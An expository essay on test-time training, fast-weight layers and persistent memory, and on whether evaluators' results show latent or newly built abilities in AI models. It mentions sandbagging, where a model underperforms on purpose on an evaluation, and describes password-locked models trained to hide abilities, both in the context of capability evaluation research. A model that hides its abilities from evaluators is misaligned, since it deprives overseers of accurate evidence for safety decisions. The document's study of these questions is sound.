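# Test-time training, persistent memory and the definition of latent ability in AI models

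## What is the frozen-weights premise, and what does it let an evaluator conclude?

The frozen-weights premise is the assumption that a model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay fixed while the model is in use, so help given in a prompt cannot change what the model is able to do. Evaluators, the people who test what AI models can do, usually make this assumption. They conclude that a model which succeeds with a good prompt had the ability all along. Test-time training, a family of methods that update some of a model's weights while it works on a test input, complicates this reasoning. So does persistent memory, which is stored text or other state that an AI system carries from one task or session to the next.

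### Weights, prompts and training

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. These strengths are called weights. During training, the model makes predictions and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on additional data to suit it to one task, such as reading radiological images, or to make it more useful in general. Deployment means putting the system into use.

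Ordinarily the weights stop changing at that point. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Keeping the weights fixed avoids two problems. New training tends to overwrite what a network learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and malicious users could easily push a model into racism if every piece of feedback changed its weights. Some chatbots seem to remember their users, but they do it by storing notes in a separate database and looking them up. The article compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

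A user can change the prompt, which is the input the model processes to produce an output. The prompt has to fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at one time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had room for about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels. A prompt can be a bare instruction or include worked examples. In an example from the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the user shows the model that "There is many reasons to celebrate" should become "There are many reasons to celebrate", then asks it to correct "She don't like going to the park." Instructions, examples and documents supplied in the prompt are called in-context help.

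A model with weights θ assigns a probability P(y | x; θ) to each possible output y given an input x. Prompting changes x, while fine-tuning changes θ.

### The evaluator's argument

Evaluators need a contrast like this because a model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, or may be able to do it but not show it. Cognitive scientists have long separated competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child taking a false-belief test, which checks whether she understands that other people can be mistaken about the world. She may fail only because the wording of the question confuses her. A language model can fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the alternative answers show the relevant competence. A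 model may also sandbag, which means performing below its capabilities on an evaluation, possibly to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions.

A latent ability is one that a system has but does not show under ordinary testing. Whether a dangerous ability is latent or missing matters a great deal for safety. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computing power, whereas a missing one has to be taught, which takes more information. A model with a latent ability and a model without it can look identical at first, since both fail. Developers face this problem in practice, and Bengio and colleagues report that several of them released models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models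 would help novices develop weapons.

So the evaluator tries better prompts. Suppose one of them works. The reasoning then goes more or less as follows:

1. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged.
2. The weights fix what the model can do.
3. Therefore, if the model succeeds under a prompt, the prompt revealed an ability that the model already had.
4. Fine-tuning changes the weights.
5. Therefore, if the model succeeds only after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have built the ability.

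Revealing, which evaluators also call elicitation, is help that brings out an ability the system already had. Building, also called teaching or capability creation, is help that gives the system an ability it lacked.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* comes close to stating the first half of the argument outright. Because the parameters do not change, the textbook describes learning from examples in a prompt as "a way to efficiently activate the knowledge learned in pre-training". (The same passage begins with the remark that learning can occur during inference, that is, while the model is in use, so the textbook does not wholly commit itself to the revealing view.)

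If the argument is sound, it makes an evaluator's work much easier. She can ask a model a thousand questions, each in a fresh context window, without changing the model, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. A success that is not a fluke shows that every copy of the model with the same weights has the ability, and will still have it next year. A long but unsuccessful search for a working prompt is at least some evidence that the model lacks the ability.

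Premise 1 is true of models as companies normally run them. Premise 2, read strictly, is nearly a tautology, because fixing θ also fixes the probability of every output for every input. But "what the model can do" then covers its response to every possible prompt, including prompts that spell out the answer. Copying a proof from the input doesn't show that a model can prove the theorem. To reach the conclusion in 3, the evaluator must also assume that the prompt did not supply what she was testing for.

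How much a prompt can supply is in dispute. The textbook says that a model that saw no Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, in pre-training will translate it badly however the user prompts it, and that the remedy is more training. This is plausible for short prompts but less obviously right for a context window that holds 25 novels, since a grammar and a dictionary would easily fit in it. If a model translated well with both in its context, one could say that it had been able to translate Inuktitut all along or that it had only been able to follow a grammar book, and the unchanged weights are compatible with either description.

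Theory gives the revealing view some conditional support. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) analyses a simplified setting in which pre-training covers many hidden tasks, and proves that examples in a frozen model's prompt reveal which of the already learned tasks applies. The result assumes that the model has already learned the task, but an evaluator of a real model does not know whether it has. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) cites some researchers who hold that examples in a prompt mainly identify a known task, and others who hold that they let a model solve tasks absent from its pre-training data.

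The second half of the argument is more cautious, with a "may" in step 5, because fine-tuning can reveal an existing ability as well as build a new one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) fine-tuned language models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough for a full recovery, and fine-tuning on one locked ability even unlocked others, including some behind different passwords. The weights changed and the score rose, but the ability had been in the model from the start. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue more generally that a gain after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs)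 does not by itself show that a new capability exists.

Testing with help has a longer history in education. In dynamic assessment, an examiner gives a learner graded help during the test and observes what the learner can do with it. The practice derives from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who objected to measuring children's intelligence by what they already knew. His zone of proximal development is the range of tasks that a learner can do with help but not alone. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, apply the idea to language models by comparing a model's performance on individual problems in different settings. They also predict which problems fall in the zone, so that a system can use demonstrations only on the queries most likely to benefit. The analogy is natural but imperfect. A pupil may learn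 from the examiner's hints and keep the new ability after the test, but a frozen model seems unable to do this, because a new session starts without the hints.

### Three questions in one

The frozen-weights premise combines three questions: whether the help changes the weights, whether its effect lasts, and whether it adds something the system lacked. For some systems, the answers differ. The questions are easy to conflate because, with a short prompt and an ordinary chatbot, the first two answers are clearly no and the third seems to follow.

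The chatbot's weights don't change when it saves notes to its database, but a note from Monday can affect an answer on Friday. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system around it, calling GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system. The notes belong to the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools, its inputs and what information persists between calls. Premise 2 concerns only the model, but people use the whole system, and evaluators often test the whole system too.

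Prefix tuning is harder to classify. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) explores whether this method can give a model complex reasoning skills. Before deployment, developers train extra vectors (lists of numbers) that steer the model, and the vectors then stay fixed. This training has a lasting effect, but it leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The vectors may count as weights too, but then the answer to the first question depends on where one draws the boundary of the model, and nothing in the evaluator's argument settles that.

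Weights can also change without a lasting effect, as in some forms of test-time training, where a developer updates them for a single problem and then discards the update. The password-locked models show that even a lasting change to the weights can add little new ability.

Evaluators care most about the third question, which is also the hardest to answer by observation. An engineer can answer the first by comparing two files of weights and the second by rerunning a test a week later. To answer the third, she has to know what the system could do before it got the help, but that is what the test was supposed to measure.

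### The challenge

The strongest general statement against the premise comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Chen and colleagues order the changes made during deployment by how long they last. The improvement from revising a draft answer lasts for one episode, updates from test-time training last for a session, and changes to the harness, such as new skills or stored memories, can accumulate indefinitely. Test-time training falls between the two categories the evaluator's argument relies on, because it changes the weights, as training does, but responds to a single query or session, as prompting does. Chen and colleagues take its growth as the clearest sign that the old divide between inference and training is "dissolving into a continuum of update timescales". One of their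 examples is a model with a periodic "sleep" phase, which moves what the model learned in context into its long-term weights. For such a model, premise 1 holds during the conversation but fails once a sleep phase updates the weights.

This is a claim about where research is heading, based on a count of papers. The survey found 87 on test-time training, in a search that it acknowledges favours recent work. That count shows a good deal of activity, but not that the models most people use have stopped being frozen. A continuum of timescales also bears only on the first two questions and not the third, because how long help lasts doesn't determine whether it adds something new. Chen and colleagues treat it as an open question whether training after the first stage amplifies latent abilities or creates new ones.

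Fan, He and colleagues (2026) go further in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, calling the wall between training and inference "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". They gave an open model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, and tools to read its weights, change them and test the result. They blocked the usual machinery of training, so the model ran only as it does in ordinary use. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems the model had not seen. The procedure was unreliable. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions of this kind, and a smaller model in the same family, with 9 billion weights, broke itself completely. Still, the successful edit came out of a conversation and stayed in the weights, which premise 1 appears to rule out.

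It is unclear whether that edit built an ability. Many of the original model's failures were answers that hit the length limit, and the edited model had fewer of them. On one problem, the original repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, while the edited version reached an answer. An edit that stops this kind of repetition permanently changes the weights, but it may not add any mathematics the model lacked.

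## What does test-time training do to a model that is solving a reasoning puzzle?

Some of the clearest evidence on test-time training comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of small visual puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new skill from very few examples. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule, so a solver can't reuse the answer to an earlier one.

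*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes a puzzle called "Color the Boxes". The input is a grid that light blue lines divide into nine boxes. The output keeps the lines and colours the boxes: black in the corners, magenta in the middle, red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left. The solver gets a few worked examples, each an input grid with its output, and must then produce the output for a new input grid. There are no written instructions. ARC grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and up to ten colours, and a puzzle usually comes with two to seven examples. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver has two attempts.

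### Training on a single puzzle

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a language model afresh on each puzzle before it answered. They used Meta's Llama 3 models, with between 1 and 8 billion weights. These do poorly on ARC as released, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on a large supply of computer-generated puzzles. The fine-tuned model, with its weights frozen and the worked examples in its prompt, is the baseline for the results below. For each test puzzle, the method then goes as follows:

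1. The researchers turn the worked examples into practice tasks. They take one example, treat its output as the unknown answer, and leave the others as the examples to learn from. A puzzle with four examples gives four of these "leave-one-out" tasks, and shuffling the order of the remaining examples gives more.
2. They make transformed copies by rotating, flipping or recolouring the grids. If every grid in Color the Boxes turns clockwise by 90 degrees, the red box moves from the top to the right in all of them, and there is still a consistent rule to find. They cap the practice set at 250 tasks.
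3. They train an adapter on the practice set. An adapter is a small set of added weights that one can train, attach and remove without touching the original model.
4. The model, with the adapter attached, answers several transformed versions of the real puzzle. The researchers undo the transformation on each answer.
5. The answers go to a vote, first among those from the same transformation and then across transformations. The top two become the two attempts.
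6. The next puzzle starts again from the original weights, with a new adapter.

In symbols, training starts from the weights θ₀ and looks for weights θ_d that minimise the total loss on the practice set D, which comes entirely from the puzzle d:

θ_d = arg min_θ Σ_{t ∈ D} L(t; θ)

The loss L is the usual one for language models, which is high when the model gives low probability to the correct next token. Training updates only the adapter's parameters in θ.

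In MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* (2025), Akyürek estimates that a query that normally takes less than a minute might take five or ten minutes with test-time training. The system described in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), which also restarts from the same base model for every puzzle, is quicker. It trains for 12 or 51 seconds, depending on the model.

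### How much the training helped

Test-time training raised the number of puzzles the smallest model solved from 5 to 29 out of 80, roughly a sixfold gain. (Akyürek and colleagues label these figures as percentages, but they also describe a loss of 11 puzzles as a 38% drop, which is correct only if 29 is a number of puzzles. The final accuracy would then be about 36%.) When they removed parts of the method one at a time, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles without the transformed copies, 11 fewer when trained on input-output pairs with no other examples alongside, and 7 fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter.

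On all 400 public validation puzzles, the score of the model with 8 billion weights rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The higher score includes the voting step, so the weight updates may not account for all of the rise. Applying the method to another team's fine-tuned model of the same size gave 53.0%. An ensemble that included a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles reached 61.9%, about level with the average human score of 60.2%, but it scored only 47.5% on puzzles the benchmark's organisers had kept back.

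These scores are now history. ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the organisation that runs the benchmark, puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, in November 2026. Progress in the annual contest has been just as fast. The winner in 2026 scored 91.25% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, against 24.03% for the winner a year earlier, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. (ARC-AGI-3, the newest test, replaces the grids with interactive environments.)

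A second experiment by Akyürek and colleagues is more informative about latent ability than the ARC scores. It used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, mostly in ordinary language, and involved no preliminary fine-tuning, transformations or voting. A frozen Llama model averaged 50.5% with ten worked examples in its prompt. When the researchers also trained it on those ten examples, it averaged 57.8%. Both conditions used the same information about the task, so the difference came from the weight updates. An evaluator who used only the prompt would have underestimated what the model could do with those examples.

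Results on individual tasks varied a good deal around the average. Accuracy on some tasks, such as matching brackets, rose by 20 to 50 percentage points, but accuracy at evaluating Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false) fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the method suits tasks with a regular structure better than tasks that need step-by-step computation, but they don't reach a firm conclusion about the reason.

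### Weights that change and change back

The evaluator's first premise, that help leaves the weights unchanged, is false in these experiments because the system changes its weights for each puzzle before answering it. The system doesn't keep those changes after the puzzle.

Test-time training keeps much of the convenience of frozen weights. Since each puzzle starts from θ₀, the order of the questions still doesn't matter, and an evaluator can repeat the test next year. But this is true only if the weights are reset after each puzzle and the model trains for each puzzle separately. If one adapter is trained for the whole test, a model's score on one task can depend on which other tasks are in the test. A shared adapter did worse on ARC but better on BIG-Bench Hard, where training on ordering five objects also helped with ordering three. A developer who cares only about the score would therefore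 sometimes have a reason to use one.

Whether the training adds an ability is a separate question. Mehul Damani, one of the researchers, told MIT that updating the weights "might develop a new skill in the model". Someone who thinks the training only reveals an existing ability could reply that the system as a whole doesn't change. If A is the training procedure, then θ_d = A(θ₀, d), and the probability of an answer y to a test grid x is P(y | x; A(θ₀, d)). Both θ₀ and A stay the same from one puzzle to the next, so the system is as fixed as any frozen model, and one could say it was already able to solve every puzzle it solves.

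Like premise 2, this is true but nearly trivial. It also attributes the ability to θ₀ and A together, whereas the evaluator wanted to attribute it to the weights, θ₀, alone. Replacing θ₀ with weights that contain no knowledge shows how much that difference matters.

### Starting from random weights

CompressARC, which Liao and Gu built, has no pre-training and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It has 76,000 weights, about a hundred thousand times fewer than the larger Llama model, and sets them at random before each puzzle. It gives its answer after 2,000 training steps, and it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, reports that each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

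The method is based on data compression. In principle, the goal is to find the shortest computer program that prints all the known grids of a puzzle and may print anything in place of the missing one. A program that stored every cell separately would be long. One that had captured the rule could be shorter because it would reuse the rule for each grid, and it would probably fill in the missing grid by the same rule. Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu gradually adjust a neural network instead.

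The network takes an array of random numbers, z, and gives a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, including the missing one. Training adjusts both the weights and the distribution of z, a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ, to minimise

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted colours, known grids)

The first term (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far z has moved from pure noise, and so how much information about the puzzle it carries. The second measures how much more information is needed to correct the network's mistakes on the known grids. The loss does not include the missing grid.

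Liao and Gu followed the training on the puzzle Color the Boxes. After 50 steps, the network's answer had light blue lines in the right places. By step 200, it had black corners and blobs of colour that stopped at the lines. By step 350, the side boxes mostly had the right colours, with a tinge of magenta in the middle, and by step 1,500 the answer was usually correct. They examined z afterwards and found the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is most of the rule. In some repeat runs, training erased one of the four pieces of information needed for the solution, and the network usually did not recover.

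A model that solves a puzzle after test-time training did not necessarily have the ability in its weights beforehand. CompressARC solves puzzles after test-time training, but its starting weights are random numbers drawn without reference to any puzzle, so they cannot have contained a rule such as the match between red and the top of the grid. Success after test-time training is therefore not enough by itself to establish a latent ability in any other model.

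One could object that the knowledge was in the design of the network. There is something to this. Liao and Gu engineered the network heavily, and used the ARC training puzzles to guide them. It treats rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and has special operations for shifting a pattern by one cell or carrying information across the grid. When they trained a U-Net, a standard network for processing images, on the same terms, it solved only 0.75% of the puzzles. So the designers' knowledge does a lot of the work. (Kamradt's search through hand-written rules, which involves no training at all, reached 40% on a different set of ARC puzzles.)

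But anyone who raises this objection has already given up the claim that the ability was in the weights, because a design is not a set of weights. And the design contains only general facts about ARC, such as that directions and colours matter. CompressARC learned the particular rule from the examples. Before that, it had an ability to learn rules of this kind, and it seems a stretch to call that an ability to solve Color the Boxes.

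We can conclude less about Llama from the CompressARC result, because Llama's weights are far from random. The preliminary fine-tuning taught it a great deal about similar puzzles, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that it may have seen the public ARC puzzles during pre-training. Some of its gain from test-time training may well come from latent ability, and CompressARC shows only that this needs separate evidence.

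The argument also applies to systems that score higher than CompressARC. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch at test time on the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports a score of about 76% for a 75-million-weight network trained only on ARC data. Both systems learned from many puzzles, so they are weaker evidence about what a single puzzle can teach, but Cognizant's result shows that a system can solve most of ARC-AGI-1 without training on internet text.

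### Specializing on one input

If Llama's gain is not simply latent ability, *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) may explain it. The paper proposes that even large models are too small to be good at everything at once. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has room for, so they overlap and interfere with one another. Test-time training lets the model temporarily give up accuracy on irrelevant inputs and use the freed capacity for the one at hand.

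They make this precise in a simplified model. Suppose the right answer to an input x is a weighted sum of concepts, f(x) = ⟨Φ(x), w⟩. There are d₁ concepts in all, but only s of them are active in any one input. The model has d₂ features to represent them with, where d₂ is much smaller than d₁. Hübotter and colleagues construct a case in which a single model trained on all the data has an average squared error of 1 − d₂/d₁. As the concepts come to outnumber the features, this approaches 1, which is no better than always answering zero. Now fit a separate model to k training examples that resemble x. If these share only a few concepts, and some further assumptions hold, the squared error is at most of the order of

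σ² s log(d₁/s) / k

where σ² is the noise in the labels. The total number of concepts matters only through a logarithm, so even an enormous number of them does little harm.

For each test input, Hübotter and colleagues found the most similar training examples and trained the model on them. For images they changed only the last layer, which turns the model's features into an answer. Accuracy rose from 98.57% to 99.01% on handwritten digits and from 78.33% to 79.39% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they tested ten of the specialized last layers, each on the whole test set, average accuracy fell to 36.38% on the digits but only to 77.04% on ImageNet. In both image tasks and in language modelling, the benefit shrank as models grew, as one would expect if test-time training helps by compensating for limited capacity.

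There are arguments both that a gain of this kind reveals an ability and that it builds one. The update used no new data, left the features unchanged and learned how to combine concepts the model already represented, which suggests the ability was already there. But a model does not retain everything it has trained on. In the language experiments, looking up the right passages in the 1.3 terabytes of training text gave the model information it may never have stored. The combination of concepts was also new. In the simplified model, no single last layer gets all the inputs right, so the original model did not already contain a specialized layer that a better prompt could have brought out.

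Each specialized digit classifier improved on one input but got much worse on the rest, which is also evidence against the idea that the training only reveals hidden ability. In Greenblatt and Roger's password-locked models, by contrast, unlocking one hidden ability brought back others. An evaluator would record a gain in ability if they tested a specialized classifier only on its own input, but a large loss if they tested it on all inputs.

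It is not clear how far this explanation applies to ARC, where the training examples come from the puzzle itself and the gains are much larger. Two of Akyürek and colleagues' results fit it. Their models with 1 and 3 billion weights did equally well after test-time training, so the smaller one had gained more, and separate adapters beat a shared one on ARC. The shared adapter's success on BIG-Bench Hard fits less well. The explanation doesn't apply to CompressARC, which has no general knowledge to specialize.

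For Llama on ARC, test-time training probably both draws on existing ability and adds new information. Training on input-output pairs alone worked much less well than practice at inferring a rule from examples, which suggests that the method draws on a skill the model already had. But the rule for a particular puzzle came from that puzzle's examples, and the transformed copies added the researchers' knowledge of which changes leave a rule intact. Without those copies, the model lost more than half of its 29 successes.

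## When a model learns as it reads, where do its weights end and its working memory begin?

Systems that use test-time training to solve ARC puzzles do that training before they answer, but other systems train while they read. They change some of their weights every few tokens, or every few hundred, so that the weights store information about the text so far. An ordinary language model keeps this information in its working memory, and its weights stay frozen. Yet for some designs, updating the weights and updating working memory are the same calculation.

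### Where a transformer stores information

Almost all large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. The attention layer computes three vectors for every token: a key, a value and a query. When a new token arrives, the layer compares the token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, then averages their values, counting those with the best-matching keys most heavily.

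The stored keys and values are activations, numbers that the network computes from its input, and they serve as the model's working memory. They preserve a lot of detail, but the list of them grows with every token, so long texts take a lot of computation to process. Much of the research on learning while reading began as an attempt to replace this list with a memory of fixed size.

### Weights that change during reading

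Fast weights are a small set of weights that a model updates as it reads, while the rest, the slow weights, stay fixed. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the 1980s. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a version in which a slow network learns to change the weights of a fast one. In dynamic evaluation, a simpler method that Mikolov and colleagues pioneered, the language model continues its training on the text it reads. It predicts the next token, compares the prediction with the real one, and takes a gradient step, a small change to the weights that reduces the error.

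Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built the updates into the architecture. In their TTT (test-time training) layers, the working memory is itself a small model with weights W. In the inner loop of learning, the layer trains this model to predict each token's value from its key, then applies it to the token's query. In the outer loop, which is ordinary training, developers adjust everything else, including how the layer makes its keys, values and queries. Sun and colleagues write that in the outer loop W is "merely a hidden state, not a parameter".

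Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention over a short stretch of text with a long-term memory M, an MLP that learns during reading. For each token x_t, the memory changes as follows:

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

The gradient ∇ℓ tends to be large when the memory predicts the token's value badly, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The term S carries some of that surprise over to later tokens. The forgetting gate α_t lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 erases everything stored so far. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, had to supply several design choices that the original did not specify. It found that adding the memory gave better results than attention alone, though the whole system did not always beat its competitors.

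The next step was to update parts of the model at several speeds. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary transformer as having only the two extremes, since attention adapts to every token and the MLPs never change after training. The paper's model, Hope, adds memory blocks that update at rates in between. The slower a block updates, the longer it keeps what it has learned.

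Tandon and colleagues returned to something close to dynamic evaluation. Their model, TTT-E2E (for end-to-end), is a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, and it continues to train on next-token prediction as it reads. The main novelty is how its starting weights, W₀, are trained. Ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well without changing. Tandon and colleagues instead ran the updates on every training text and optimized W₀ to predict well as the updates take place. In a toy model without attention, dynamic evaluation, which starts from ordinarily trained weights, did only slightly better than no memory, but the same updates from the specially trained W₀ did almost as well as full attention.

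*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to work with existing models. The MLP in a modern transformer usually has three weight matrices. The method freezes two and updates the last as the model reads, which requires some further training but no new fast-weight layers.

| System | What changes | How often | When it resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT layers | A small model inside each layer | Every 16 tokens | At the start of each text |
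| Titans | A separate memory MLP | Every token, with gradients computed in chunks | Whenever the forgetting gate erases it |
| Hope | Memory blocks of several speeds | Often in fast blocks, rarely in slow ones | No single moment; fast blocks forget sooner |
| TTT-E2E | One MLP in each of the last quarter of the blocks | Every 1,000 tokens or so | Between documents |
| In-Place TTT | The last matrix of the MLP, in chosen layers | Every 512 to 1,024 tokens for best results | Between documents |

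### The same memory under two names

The simplest TTT layer has a single matrix W as its memory. For a key k and a value v, its loss is ½‖Wk − v‖², and the gradient of this loss is (Wk − v)kᵀ. One gradient step with learning rate η is therefore

W ← W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

Suppose that W starts at 0 and that the layer computes all the gradients at this starting point. Then Wk is 0 every time, and each step simply adds ηvkᵀ. After reading a series of tokens, the layer has

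W = η Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

and its output for a query q is

Wq = η Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q)

The last formula describes linear attention, which compares the query with each key and adds up the values, weighting each by how closely its key matches. Ordinary attention also passes the comparisons through an exponential function and scales the results to add up to 1.

For example, let k₁ = (1,0) with v₁ = 3, k₂ = (0,1) with v₂ = 5, and η = 1. Training gives W = 3·(1,0) + 5·(0,1) = (3,5), and the query q = (1,0) returns 3. Linear attention, which does no training, compares q with the two keys, gets 1 and 0, and returns 3×1 + 5×0 = 3. From the numbers alone, an engineer who finds (3,5) in the computer's memory could equally call them weights that the layer has learned or a running total of activations.

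The result is different if the keys overlap and the layer takes its steps one after another, each from the current W. Suppose the second key is also (1,0) and its value is still 5. With all gradients taken at W = 0, the two values add and the query returns 8. With sequential steps, W is (3,0) after the first token, so the layer already predicts 3 for this key. The second step corrects the error of 2, and the query returns 5, the newer value. If the keys overlap only in part, as with k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), sequential learning returns the correct 5 for the second key but 4.92 instead of 3 for the first, because storing the second value changes what the layer returns for the first key. In the original example the keys were at right angles, so the first step did not affect the prediction for the second key and the two methods agreed.

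Sequential steps of this kind follow the delta rule, the basis of an architecture called DeltaNet. Sun and colleagues found that taking all the gradients at the start hurts language modelling, while strictly sequential steps are slow on modern chips, so they use groups of 16 tokens as a compromise. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes linear attention, DeltaNet and standard attention as different ways of fitting a regression to the tokens in the context. In that sense, even a model with frozen weights fits a regression to its input as it reads.

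### Do these layers memorize?

The derivation above covers only a linear memory that starts at 0. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) extend it to memories with several layers, provided the last layer is linear and has no constant term. The output is still a query applied to a sum of keys and values, but all three first go through learned transformations. From this and a series of experiments, they conclude that such memories do not really store and look up key-value pairs.

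Most of Liu and colleagues' experiments used LaCT, a test-time training design that updates in large chunks. When they gave a trained model extra gradient steps per update, its memory fitted the key-value pairs better but its performance fell. They then retrained the model with the sign of the update reversed, so that every step made the fit worse. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Using keys in place of queries gave 16.18. Reducing the layer to plain linear attention gave 16.80, only 0.37 worse than the original. The best variant, which updated just the last layer of the memory, beat linear attention by 0.87.

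Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, replies that the reversed sign is weaker evidence than it seems. LaCT's loss depends only on the match between prediction and value, so reversing the updates flips the sign of what the memory stores. A network trained with reversed updates can learn to flip the sign back when it reads from the memory. In the example above, the memory would hold (−3,−5), the next layer would multiply by −1, and the query would still return 3.

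Hu also intervened on trained models that Sun and colleagues had released. Their TTT layers use a squared error like the one above, with an added normalization. The test text was about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*. In the smaller of two models, freezing the fast weights raised perplexity from 12.77 to 54.18, and reversing the updates without retraining raised it to about 2,600. But removing the part of the update that comes from the memory's current prediction raised it only to 13.15. In the simple delta rule, this part replaces an old value with a new one. The model therefore depends heavily on what it writes into its fast weights and much less on correcting earlier entries, at least when it reads a novel. The result might differ for a text full of changing facts.

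The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Linear attention is itself a kind of memory. In the example, the query returned 3 because the matrix had stored it. Liu and colleagues have good evidence that a closer fit in the inner loop doesn't make a better layer, but this doesn't show that the layer fails to store information from the text. LaCT can also handle tasks that require exact lookup. *GradMem* (2026), which tested small models on retrieving values by key, describes LaCT as a strong baseline with erratic results.

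The analysis also applies to In-Place Test-Time Training, which uses the same kind of loss as LaCT. Its update only adds a product of activations and target values to the existing matrix, so the changed MLP's output is the original MLP's output plus a linear-attention term. Feng and colleagues' model rewrites one of its pre-trained weight matrices as it reads, but an extra attention layer beside a frozen matrix could produce exactly the same output.

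### Prompts as weight changes

Conversely, one can describe ordinary in-context learning as a change to the weights. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues drop most of the simplifying assumptions and ask what change to the MLP would have the same effect as the prompt.

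For a given token, let a be the vector that the attention layer passes to the MLP without the prompt, and a′ the vector it passes with the prompt. Let W be the MLP's first matrix. The task is to find a change M such that (W + M)a = Wa′. The smallest one is

M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Take W = (2,3), a = (1,0) and a′ = (1,1). Without the prompt the result is Wa = 2, and with it Wa′ = 5. The formula gives M = (3,0). Adding M to W gives (5,3), which multiplied by the original a is also 5, so the edit has the same effect as the prompt. Dherin and colleagues call the edit implicit because the computer never carries it out. They checked the full version of the formula in a ten-layer transformer, and the outputs agreed to within about a millionth. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a block like those in Gemma, Google's family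 of open models.

This result is weaker than "prompting is training" suggests. The formula holds for any weights, including random ones, so an implicit edit is not evidence that the model has learned anything useful. Dherin and colleagues write the edits as a form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way. They need linear attention and specially chosen weights to recover gradient descent on the actual examples in the prompt.

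The edit is also different for each token. Suppose another token has a = (0,1), and the prompt changes this to (1,1) as well. With the prompt the result should be 5, but the edited matrix (5,3) returns 3, just as the original matrix did, so this token needs its own edit. Fine-tuning, by contrast, makes one change that applies to every later input. In a one-layer model, Dherin and colleagues approximated the separate edits with a single fixed one, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more tokens, up to 100.

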